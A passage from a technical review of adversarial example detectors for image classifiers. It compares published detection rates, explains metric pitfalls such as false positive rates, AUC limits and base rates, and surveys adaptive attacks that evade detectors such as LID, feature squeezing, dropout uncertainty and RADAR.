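The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. FGSM at 8/255 changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.74 in $L_2$ distance, roughly ten times the average CW change in this experiment. FGSM also shifts nearly every pixel by the same amount, and a network may be able to learn to recognise that pattern. However, Carlini and Wagner found the detector hard to train, so a better-trained one might catch more CW images. They also don't give the false positive rate that goes with the 99%.

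They found a similar drop in detection for Bayesian uncertainty on MNIST. It caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images at a false positive rate below 1%, but only 75% of CW images.

An attack that is weak against a classifier isn't always easy to detect, though. In their original tests on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing and LID both did much better against CW than against FGSM. CW is stronger in that it fools the classifier with smaller changes, but at low confidence it produces the kind of images that many clean-only detectors catch best. A test that uses only low-confidence CW can therefore make a clean-only detector look better than it is, much as FGSM did for the detector by Metzen and colleagues.

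Testing against several attacks helps only if the attacks differ in relevant ways. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that running both BIM and PGD adds little, because they are nearly identical. It also advises against using FGSM as the only attack, because its inventors designed it to demonstrate that networks behave almost linearly, not to test defences.

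### Settings in the main tests

The table lists the main settings from tests of the detectors discussed so far. Budgets are for the $L_\infty$ norm unless it says otherwise.

| Detector and test | Attack | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, original test on CIFAR-10 | BIM | 2/255 |
| Feature squeezing, original test on CIFAR-10 | CW | kappa 10, targeted |
| Feature squeezing, test by Aldahdooh and colleagues | FGSM | 8/255 and 16/255 |
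| Feature squeezing, test by Aldahdooh and colleagues | PGD | 8/255 and 16/255; $L_2$ budgets from 0.3125 to 1 |
| Feature squeezing, test by Aldahdooh and colleagues | CW, $L_\infty$ | kappa 0, untargeted |
| LID, original test | BIM | stopped at first misclassification, or after 50 steps |
| LID, original test | CW | kappa 0 |
| LID, test by Athalye and colleagues | High-confidence attack | 3.8/255 |
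| LID, test by Lu and colleagues | CW | kappa from 0 to 40, untargeted |
| Logits under noise, test by Roth and colleagues | PGD | 8/255, 10 to 1,000 steps |
| Student networks | PGD | 4/255 to 16/255 |
| GradID, CIFAR-10 and COCO | FGSM | 2.0/255 |
| GradID, CIFAR-10 and COCO | PGD | 2.6/255, 40 steps of 5.1/255 |
| GradID, CIFAR-10 and COCO | BIM | 7.7/255, 10 steps of 2.6/255 |
| GradID, CIFAR-10 and COCO | CW | $c$ = 2, kappa 2, 500 steps |
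| GradID, SVHN | PGD | 8/255, 10 steps of 2/255 |
| USAD | FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW | 1/255 to 8/255 |
| *GraphRectify* | PGD | 8/255, 20 steps of 2/255 |

The original test of feature squeezing ran BIM at a quarter of today's usual perturbation budget, and GradID's test did the same with FGSM. CW settings vary so much that a difference in detection rates between two papers may have little to do with the detectors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that even recent tests of the attacks themselves use different models and measures of success, implement the attacks inconsistently, and often give them unequal amounts of computation.

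### Checking the strength of an attack

The first thing to check is the attack's success rate against the classifier without the detector. PGD with a budget of 8/255 should fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image. If the network still gets 40% right, the attack is probably faulty, and the detection rate may not hold against a working one. CW normally has no fixed budget and can reach 100% on an ordinary network, so the average size of its changes is a better measure of how hard the test was than its success rate.

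*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives several more checks of this kind. Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks, and a larger budget should raise the success rate. With a large enough budget, the attack should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the search has probably got stuck, as it did in the adaptive attack on LID.

Results at a single budget can leave out a lot, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting attack success against the budget and, separately, against the number of iterations or queries to the model. For a detector, the same plots should also show the detection rate, which may rise or fall as the budget grows. The most useful figure is the share of all images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Its highest value at or below the stated budget shows what an attacker could achieve with that attack by choosing a smaller change.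 For CW, the matching curve varies kappa from 0 until the changes become too large to count as slight.

Doubling the number of attack steps should leave the success rate about the same. If the rate rises, the original attack hadn't finished. The detection rate should also hold steady. It has to be checked separately because extra steps can push an image deeper into the wrong class after the label has changed. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed this check, with nearly the same detection rate at 10 and 1,000 steps.

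Trying a few step sizes would show whether an unusual choice, such as GradID's, affected the result. Several random restarts would show whether the attack depends on its starting point. A paper should also report whether the attack stopped at the first misclassification and whether it kept the last image or the best one.

These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them doesn't prove that a detector is good. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy every item. For example, LID would have looked strong against CW at a kappa of 0 no matter how many extra steps the attack ran, because its weakness appeared only at higher confidence.

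## Why do published detection rates disagree?

Two papers can test the same detector against the same attack and publish different results because they use different thresholds, measures, test images and classifiers. Later papers often use feature squeezing and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as baselines, so the results published for these two detectors show how large the differences can be.

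### The same detection rate at 12% and 99% false positives

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares a new detector with several older ones, including a Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector caught 95% of PGD images with both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer as the classifier. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were attacked, was 89% on the ResNet-18 and 49% on the transformer. If half the test images were attacked, as the paper's other figures imply, the detector flagged about 12% of clean images on the ResNet-18 and about 99% on the transformer. A table of detection rates alone would not show that the detector was useless on the transformer.

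Kaul and colleagues set the threshold to flag 15% of clean training images. A threshold's false positive rate on new images can be far from the intended rate, so papers need to report the rate on new images.

### AUC and accuracy

AUC covers every threshold, so one detection rate can't be converted into an AUC, but it does limit what the AUC can be. If a detector catches a share $d$ of attacked images and flags a share $f$ of clean ones, then

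$$d(1-f) \;\le\; \mathrm{AUC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-d).$$

Any image above the threshold outscores any image below it. The lower limit follows from the pairs with the attacked image above the threshold and the clean image below it, and the upper limit follows from the pairs where those positions are reversed.

These limits can expose errors. Kaul and colleagues also ran the Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients. On the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis detector caught 89% of these images, and its precision implies a false positive rate of about 12%. Its AUC must then be at least 0.78, but they report 0.55, so these rates and the AUC can't come from the same scores on the same images.

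A detector can also have a detection rate of zero and a fairly good AUC. In the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, LID flagged no images, clean or attacked, in five of 17 attack settings on Tiny ImageNet because its logistic regression put every image on the clean side of the threshold. The attacked images might still have scored higher than the clean ones, and an AUC would have measured that difference.

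Accuracy, the share of all test images that the detector sorts correctly, depends on the threshold and on the mix of images. When half the images are attacked, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. Kaul and colleagues aimed for a 20% false positive rate with feature squeezing, and their figures imply that the actual rate was about 21%. Even if squeezing had caught every attack, its accuracy would have been only about 89.5%. Their own detector had a false positive rate of about 2% against CW, so its accuracy could have reached about 99%.

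The ceiling mattered for the Square attack, where squeezing caught 98.2% of attacked images but had an accuracy of only 88.5%. In another of their tests, squeezing flagged about 10% of clean images, judging by its precision and recall (the detection rate), and its accuracy on the Square attack was 94.5%, one percentage point higher than the new detector's.

### Which images count

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then fools it on 60 of those 90. The detector flags 48 of the 60 successful attacks, 6 of the 30 failed ones, and 5 of the 10 images that the classifier got wrong from the start. The detection rate depends on which images the researchers include:

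| Images counted | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on correctly labelled images | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| All attacks on correctly labelled images | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| All misclassified images after the attack | 53 of 70 | 76% |
| All attacked images | 59 of 100 | 59% |

Aldahdooh and colleagues calculate detection rates over successful attacks only, as Xu and colleagues did in the original test of feature squeezing. Kaul and colleagues calculate them over all adversarial samples. The choice hardly matters for PGD at 8/255, which almost always succeeds on an undefended network, but it can matter a lot for FGSM.

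A test also needs a rule for whether to include clean images that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier's predictions tend to be less stable on these images, so feature squeezing probably flags them more often. Leaving them out would make the false positive rate look lower than it will be in use. The Tiny ImageNet classifier in the review was only 65% accurate, so this choice could affect about a third of its clean images.

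### The classifier under attack

Changing the classifier changes both the clean activations and the attacked images. In Kaul and colleagues' tests, MagNet's accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.9% on the ResNet-18 to 49.4% on the transformer, while squeezing's accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 70.3%.

Detection rates also depend on which network the attacker used to make the images. Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked a second CIFAR-10 network, identical to the first except for one extra dropout layer, and tested the resulting images on the original classifier and its detectors. With PGD at 8/255, LID's detection rate fell from 94.4% for direct attacks to 2.8% for transferred ones, while feature squeezing's rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. These rates cover only images that fooled the classifier. The transferred images may lie less deep inside the wrong class, which would make them easier for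 feature squeezing to detect. LID was also trained on direct attacks, and that training apparently didn't generalise to transferred ones. A paper that tested only one kind of attack could therefore rank either detector far above the other, depending on which kind it used.

### Feature squeezing as a baseline

The table compares three tests of feature squeezing on CIFAR-10.

| | Xu and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues | Kaul and colleagues |
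|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezers | Three kinds | Three kinds | One 2 by 2 median filter |
| False positive rate | 4.9% | 5.1% | About 21% |
| Attacked images counted | Successful | Successful | All |
| FGSM | 20.8% | 29.3% at 8/255 | 47.9% at 8/255 |
| PGD | 55.0% (BIM, 2/255) | 8.2% at 8/255 | 69.9% and 83.4% |
| CW | 98.1% to 100%, targeted, kappa 10 | 56.2%, untargeted, kappa 0 | 93.2%, kappa 0 |

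Kaul and colleagues used PGD budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 but didn't clearly label which detection rate belongs to which budget. Squeezing usually does worse at larger budgets, so 69.9% is probably the result for 8/255. That is still more than eight times the rate in the review.

The threshold alone probably doesn't explain this gap. Allowing 21% false positives instead of 5% would raise detection from 8% to 70% only if most PGD images scored between the two thresholds. Squeezing barely changes the network's output for PGD images deep inside the wrong class, so their scores should be near zero, below both thresholds. More likely, PGD left the images closer to the decision boundary in the newer test, because of the network or the number of steps.

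Using a single squeezer probably makes little difference here, since the median filter alone did almost as well as the full combination in the original CIFAR-10 tests. On other datasets, though, a defender who uses only this filter loses the protection of the other squeezers, such as rounding to one bit on MNIST.

Both later tests set kappa to 0 for CW, but their detection rates differ by 37 percentage points. The threshold again seems a minor factor, since squeezing still caught 90% of CW images in the test with about 10% false positives. The tests used different networks, and Aldahdooh and colleagues used the $L_\infty$ version of CW with only 200 iterations.

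No two of these three columns can be compared fairly, because too many settings changed at once. Sharma and Chen's experiments are a better guide to the attack's effect, because only its strength varied.

### LID as a baseline

For LID, the four tests below differ in their training data as well as their measures. All of them used CIFAR-10.

| Test | Training data | Measure | FGSM | PGD or BIM | CW, kappa 0 |
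|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Same attack | AUC | 82.4% | 82.5% or 99.8% (BIM) | 98.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | Same attack and kappa | AUC | – | – | 99.1% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | Same attack | Detection rate (false positives) | 53.0% (3.8%) | 94.4% (1.8%) | 64.5% (20.6%) |
| Drenkow and colleagues | About 4,000 clean images | AUC | 49.5% | 52.5% | 53.5% |

The limits on AUC help compare the first three rows. For FGSM, the review's figures allow an AUC anywhere from 51% to 98%, which is consistent with the original 82.4%. For CW, they allow at most 92.7%, well below the original 98.9%, so LID did worse against CW in the review whatever the threshold.

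The review may have used the wrong number of neighbours. Ma and colleagues chose 20 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN, while Aldahdooh and colleagues list 30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for SVHN. Any effect was probably small, because Ma and colleagues found that AUC changed little with the number of neighbours. The differences in network and CW version seem more likely causes.

The first two rows are a reasonably fair comparison for CW, since both tests used the same networks and confidence setting. The last row is for a different detector, the clean-only version of LID. For a newly proposed clean-only detector, beating the attack-trained LID is harder than beating the clean-only version.

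### Eight detectors tested together

Aldahdooh and colleagues avoided many of these problems in 2021 by running eight detectors on the same classifiers against the same static, untargeted attacks. Three of the detectors were trained on adversarial examples: KD+BU, LID and NSS, which uses the pixel statistics of natural photographs.

The other five detectors learned only from clean images: feature squeezing, MagNet, neural-network invariant checking (NIC), deep neural rejection (DNR) and SFAD. DNR trains new classifiers on several of the original classifier's layers, combines their outputs, and flags an image when the combined confidence is low. SFAD also trains new classifiers on those layers, but it adds a measure of uncertainty and checks whether their label matches the original classifier's.

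The table gives the average detection rate over all attacks made directly on the classifier, with the false positive rate in brackets. Both are percentages.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU, attack-trained | 53.0 (2.3) | 46.3 (3.9) | 48.7 (8.6) | 30.6 (1.9) |
| LID, attack-trained | 76.1 (1.2) | 67.1 (10.0) | 58.5 (10.8) | 45.9 (8.1) |
| NSS, attack-trained | 77.2 (0.0) | 47.9 (6.6) | 54.2 (0.5) | 44.8 (21.9) |
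| Feature squeezing | 94.6 (5.3) | 43.9 (5.1) | 35.1 (5.1) | 28.6 (5.3) |
| MagNet | 78.7 (0.2) | 10.1 (0.8) | 40.4 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.9) |
| DNR | 67.2 (10.0) | 27.2 (10.0) | 34.5 (10.0) | not tested |
| SFAD | 90.0 (10.8) | 51.7 (10.9) | 49.8 (11.0) | 35.5 (16.4) |
| NIC | 99.8 (10.1) | 78.7 (10.1) | 85.7 (10.0) | 100 (10.1) |

Training on attacks gave no consistent advantage. NIC, which trains only on clean data, had the highest average on every dataset. But the other four clean-only detectors all did worse on the three colour datasets than LID, which trains on attacks, even though most of them did well on MNIST.

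The detectors' false positive rates differ too much for a strict ranking. DNR, SFAD and NIC can be compared fairly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where all three flagged 10% to 11% of clean images. MagNet's threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean colour images but flagged fewer than 1%, so its detection rates were measured at a much stricter threshold than the others'. The review also left out the part of MagNet that repairs images before classification.

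The averages also depend on the choice of attacks. Ten of the 18 attack settings on CIFAR-10 are versions of PGD or BIM, which NIC detects well. If FGSM at 8/255, PGD at 8/255 and CW at a kappa of 0 were weighted equally, LID would average 70.6% and NIC 68.4%, reversing their order.

NIC's results on Tiny ImageNet are hard to believe. It detected exactly 100% of successful attacks in all 17 settings, and in four more where the attacker saw only the classifier's outputs. Some of these attacks were so weak that the classifier still labelled over 40% of images correctly. NIC may have been responding to a difference in how the software processed clean and attacked images. The researchers could check this by processing the clean images in the same way as the attacked ones.

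The review wasn't fully independent, since Aldahdooh had also led the work on SFAD, though SFAD didn't rank first. The comparison by Kaul and colleagues is newer but includes their own detector, which trains on attacks and performed best in nearly every test.

### Ten attacks among 10,000 inputs

With 10 attacks among 10,000 inputs, a detector that catches 85% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, roughly the original result for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, raises about 8.5 true alarms and 500 false ones. Only one alarm in 60 is real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

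$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Precision on a test set that is half adversarial is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. The median filter by Kaul and colleagues detects 69.9% of PGD examples and wrongly flags 21% of clean inputs, so about 77% of its alarms are real in a balanced test. If only 10 of 10,000 inputs were attacks, it would raise about 7 true alarms and 2,100 false ones, a precision of 0.3%.

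At 85% detection, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% for half the alarms to be real. Even measuring a rate that low is difficult, because the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would produce only eight or nine false alarms.

Attacks aren't always rare, though. If one input in ten is an attack, the same detector with 5% false positives raises 850 true alarms and 450 false ones per 10,000 inputs. False alarms are also less disruptive if they trigger a second automatic check than if they send a drone back to base.

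### Attacks that get through

An attack does its damage only if the classifier gets the image wrong and the detector lets it pass. If an attack fools the classifier on a share $s$ of images, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those, the share that gets through is

$$s(1-d).$$

A failed attack doesn't raise this measure, even if the detector doesn't flag it. The measure should be reported with the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input would reduce it to zero.

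Kaul and colleagues report a similar measure, which they call end-to-end accuracy. It adds the attacked images that the detector blocks to the clean images that pass and get the right label. But it counts a failed attack as an error if the detector lets it through, and it combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number that again depends on the mix of clean and attacked images.

The review's figures allow an approximate estimate of the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that fool the classifier and evade detection. The estimate is approximate because the classifier's error rate under attack includes the roughly 11% of images it misclassified before any attack.

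| Detector | False positives | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | CW, kappa 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% | 99% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | 5.1% | 60% | 91% | 35% |
| MagNet | 0.8% | 85% | 99% | 69% |
| SFAD | 10.9% | 27% | 70% | 10% |
| NIC | 10.1% | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| LID, trained on each attack | 1.8% to 20.6% | 40% | 6% | 28% |

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the highest number in each row matters more than the average. NIC stops every PGD attack, but the much simpler FGSM gets past it on nearly half the images. PGD gets past feature squeezing 91% of the time, compared with 94% if a detector flagged 5.1% of images at random.

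The CW column probably understates the danger, because the attack failed on 21% of images even without a detector, which is unusual for CW.

The same problem affects the review's high-confidence attack, which Aldahdooh and colleagues modelled on the one Athalye and colleagues had used to break LID. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the classifier still labelled 46.5% of images correctly, whereas Athalye and colleagues had cut accuracy to 2% with less than half that budget. LID caught 44.6% of the successful attacks in the review, so about 30% of all attacked images fooled the classifier and escaped detection, compared with about 95% in the test by Athalye and colleagues. Training on the attack may account for some of LID's better result in the review, but the weaker attack must account for much of it, because only 53.5% of the images could have got through even if LID had caught nothing.

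## What happens when the attack is aimed at the detector too?

An adaptive attacker looks for a slightly altered image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. If $S$ is the set of allowed changes, the attacker needs a $\delta$ in $S$ with

$$C(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x+\delta) \leq \tau.$$

A static attack tries to fool the classifier and ignores the detector. It returns one of the many images within the perturbation budget that fool the classifier, so even if the detector flags that image, another might still pass. Only an adaptive test, which targets both the classifier and the detector, measures how much harder the detector makes the attacker's task.

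Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has settled every detail of the defence. The attacker may use all of those details and must respect only the stated rules, such as the perturbation budget. If the defender then changes the detector, the attacker may design a new attack.

Researchers usually attack the detector and the classifier together by adding a term for the detector's score to the attack's loss and minimising the total. How they define that term can decide whether the attack succeeds, as it did with dropout uncertainty.

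### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only in training, but Feinman and colleagues leave it on when the network classifies an image, run the network many times, and check whether the predictions agree. This is the Bayesian uncertainty in KD+BU. If $F_{r_1}, \ldots, F_{r_L}$ are the predicted probabilities in $L$ random runs, the score is

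$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|F_{r_i}(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_{r_i}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

The score is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. If two runs of a two-class network give "cat" probabilities of 99% and 95%, the score is 0.0008. If they give 100% and 60%, it is 0.08. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner flagged images that scored above 0.02. They used 30 runs and found that using more than 20 made little difference.

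In their static test, the detector caught 75% of CW examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Most of the other detectors they tested did worse on CIFAR-10.

For their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the dropout detector into one model with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which the model outputs whenever the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. They then ran CW against this model. The same method had already evaded two detectors that use a second neural network, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the attacked images.

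The problem was in the objective, where the loss varied too much in scale for any value of CW's constant $c$ to work. The uncertainty score is computed from probabilities, which barely change once the network is confident. If two runs give 99.99% and 99.98%, the score is 0.000000005, more than ten million times smaller than the 0.08 above.

Their second objective left out the uncertainty score, because uncertainty will be low anyway if nearly every random version of the network confidently gives the target label. They instead averaged the ordinary CW loss over several fixed versions of the network, and this attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

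The attack did have to change images more to evade the detector. The average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was nearly visible to people, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it was still invisible.

### What a failed attack is worth

The detector caught 60% of adaptive attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, and they could have reported that figure had they stopped there. Their second attempt was more successful against the same networks and detector, with the same attacker knowledge, so the 60% figure was the result of a poor search for adversarial examples.

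A successful adaptive attack produces an image that anyone can check, but a failed one is only weak evidence that no such image exists, because the search may have missed it. The adaptive attack on LID failed for a similar reason, and the good results of the batch test USAD against adaptive PGD are uncertain in the same way.

Sometimes the result of an adaptive attack shows that the attack itself was faulty. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including one that detects attacks on speech recognition. That detector transcribes part of a recording and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack with no limit on the size of the change, but it failed on some recordings. It should always have succeeded, because an attacker with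 no limit can replace the whole recording. Tramèr and colleagues' own version succeeded every time. The median largest change was 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 without the detector.

Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does no better than a static one. The adaptive attacker knows more about the defence, so this result suggests that the attack is poorly suited to it.

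### Ten detectors, and none held

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a static CW attack. An attacker who knew the detector could evade any of the ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The table lists the cases with comparable figures. The last two columns show the average $L_2$ change the attacker needed without and with the detector.

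| Detector and dataset | Trained on attacks? | Static CW examples caught | Change without detector | Change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | Yes | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network, MNIST | Yes | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 81% (28% false positives) | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density, MNIST | No | Most, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
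| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | No | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | No | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

Static results are a poor guide to adaptive ones. On MNIST, the two detectors that caught 98% or more of static attacks forced the attacker to change the image only about 10% more, while dropout uncertainty caught fewer static attacks but forced an increase of 80%. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective, and they reason that an attacker who can fool one network should be able to fool two.

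They concluded that researchers know of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. The differences detectors had picked up came from the particular attacks used or from quirks of the data, such as the blank border in MNIST images. Results from ten detectors can't establish this for every possible detector, but the ten relied on quite different signals.

### Four more detectors, and a better objective

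Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* why adding the classifier and detector losses together often misleads an attack. Suppose an attack succeeds when both losses are below zero. An image with losses of 1 and −5 fails, but its sum is −4. An image with losses of −0.5 and −0.5 succeeds, but its sum is only −1, so a search that minimises the sum ranks the failing image higher. They call this perturbation waste, because the attack has used its limited perturbation budget on a condition it had already met.

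Weighting the two terms differently can help, but the right weight varies from image to image and may change during the search. Bryniarski and colleagues instead designed an attack in which each step works only on whichever condition the image still fails, fooling the classifier or evading the detector. A second version also avoids undoing progress on the other condition.

They tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

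- The Honeypot defence plants a weakness in the classifier during training, so that attacks tend to exploit it, and flags images whose activations match the planted pattern. It learns this pattern from images that the defender has marked, not from adversarial examples.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's activations for clean and adversarial images.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed image. A detector then learns to separate clean from adversarial inputs using the differences, which presumably requires adversarial examples.
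- The SPAM detector borrows its features from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It measures how neighbouring pixels depend on one another and trains on clean and attacked images.

The Honeypot defence comes closest to being clean-only, although it alters the classifier. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded, meaning the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and the detector raised no alarm. For the new attack, it shows results from the better of the two versions. At the thresholds used, the detectors flagged 5% of clean images, except in the last column.

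| Detector | Designers' own tests | New attack, 2.6/255 | New attack, 8/255 | New attack, 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| SID, CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM, ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

With a budget of 8/255, the classifier got every image wrong and the detectors flagged none of them. Most attacks still went undetected when the threshold was strict enough to reject half of all clean images. At the smaller budget, DLA did somewhat better, stopping about one attack in six.

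The Honeypot and DLA teams confirmed that the new images evaded their detectors. The SPAM result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original classifier for the SPAM features with their own small neural network.

The Honeypot defence also shows how misleading a static test can be. Its detector separated clean images from FGSM-attacked ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.4%.

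### Clean-only detectors under adaptive attack

The detector by Roth and colleagues adds noise to an image and measures how the logits change. It is a clearer test of the clean-only approach because its statistics come from clean images. Tramèr and colleagues explained why it catches ordinary attacks. Its score rises when the network's confidence in its label is unusually high, which tends to happen with PGD, and when noise easily changes that label, which happens with CW at a low kappa.

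An adversarial example can have normal confidence and stability. To make one, Tramèr and colleagues looked for images whose logits matched those of a clean image from another class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, these images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the attack also took the detector's noise into account, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on that classifier.

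This attack might work less well on a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another class's logits is hard on such a network, and they leave open how well the detector would work on one.

They applied the same idea to a generative classifier, which labels an image with the class whose model fits it best. Its detector rejected predictions that differed too much from the average for clean training images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 10% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and none of those that made an image's internal features resemble those of a clean image from another class.

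*Learning to Verify* gives more recent results for three simple scores that need only clean data: the classifier's highest probability, an "energy" computed from all the logits, and a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations. Targeted attacks against each score evaded it at least 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of larger photographs. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was below 3% for all three scores, so the attacked images nearly always looked more normal than the clean ones.

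### If the attacker can't see the detector

Defenders can object that a real attacker rarely has the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner tested whether an attack can work without them. They trained two copies of a protected system on separate halves of the data, attacked one copy, and tried the resulting images on the other.

On MNIST, 98% of the transferred attacks succeeded both without a detector and with the detector that adds an "adversarial" class, while the average $L_2$ change rose from 5.1 to 5.3. For dropout uncertainty, 90% of the images made for one network worked on another, and 98% did when the attacker made the changes 15% larger. An attacker who knew only the type of detector and had similar data was at little disadvantage.

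Lacking access to the classifier itself seems to hinder the attacker much more. Without any detector, transferred attacks changed images by 5.1 on average and direct attacks by 2.05, and people begin to notice changes on MNIST at around 3.8. So secrecy can protect a system, but most of this protection would exist without the detector.

The 98% is also higher than transfer attacks usually achieve. Tramèr and colleagues write that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time and need a very similar source network. Carlini and Wagner didn't limit how much the attack could change the input, which probably explains most of the difference. An attacker who can make only small changes and has no similar data might well fail.

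However, an attacker may not need to know about the detector. High-confidence CW examples made to fool only the classifier still got past both feature squeezing and LID.

### If the detector is random

The evidence for randomness is better. Evading dropout uncertainty required the largest increase in distortion of any detector that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10, and it was the only one of the ten that they didn't consider completely broken. An image has to fool many versions of the network at once to pass it, which is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker can't see. Carlini and Wagner called randomness the most promising direction for future work.

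Later results for randomized detectors were less encouraging. The more elaborate version of Roth and colleagues' detector uses ten kinds of noise and thousands of samples per image, but it caught only 10% of the images from the first logit-matching attack, compared with 17% for a single kind of noise. The speech detector gained almost nothing from choosing at random how much of the recording to check. Feature squeezing lost most of the benefit of a random cut-off once the attacker planned for it.

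A randomized system also gives the attacker several chances. Tramèr and colleagues found that the generative classifier mislabelled even unaltered MNIST digits 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random draw, so someone could submit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it. If a detector has a 90% chance of catching an image on each independent try, the image has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The defender can prevent repeated tries by blocking a client after the first alarm, but false alarms would then block legitimate clients too.

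### If the attacker is careless

Many attackers may run a standard attack from a public library. A detector that stops them has some value, and the static results are the right evidence for that limited claim.

Tramèr and colleagues consider defending against a naive attacker easy and uninteresting, and recommend that papers move results against static attacks to an appendix as a sanity check. That seems right for a paper that claims security, but a bit harsh for an operator who mostly faces attackers using copied code.

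Even the limited claim needs testing at more than one setting of each attack. A careless attacker might raise kappa or use a larger budget for no particular reason, and either change can get past feature squeezing. An operator also can't count on attackers staying careless, since one skilled person can publish a tool that others can use.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

A defender can also drop the clean-only condition and train the detector on the attacks that beat it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, call their version RADAR. The detector is an ordinary image network with two outputs, "clean" and "adversarial". They trained six such networks on PGD images, then on images made with Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack, which targets the classifier and the detector together.

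After the first round of training, the detectors identified ordinary PGD with an AUC of 100%, but adaptive attacks usually beat them. After the second round, almost none of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The table shows the share that succeeded, averaged over the six detectors, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and thresholds set for 5% false positives.

| Dataset | Before RADAR | After RADAR |
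|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 0% |

The detectors also did well on attacks made against classifiers they hadn't trained with. Lapid and colleagues stress that the classifier keeps its accuracy because they never alter it, but at this threshold the system would reject one clean image in 20.

There are several reasons to doubt these results. Lapid and colleagues tested RADAR only on ordinary PGD, which was also the attack used in training, and on a close variant of it. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against using their attack on new defences without first adapting it.

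It is also suspicious that attacks on RADAR generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, with success rates of up to 17% at some settings. A larger budget still allows small changes, so a good search should never do worse with it. The attacks were probably making changes that RADAR had learned to recognise, when smaller ones would have worked better. Their step size of 0.03, about half the full budget, may have made small adjustments difficult.

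Lapid and colleagues observed that the attack's loss fell to zero before the extra training but levelled off at a high value after it. They interpreted this as resilience, but the loss would also level off if the attack's search had got stuck.

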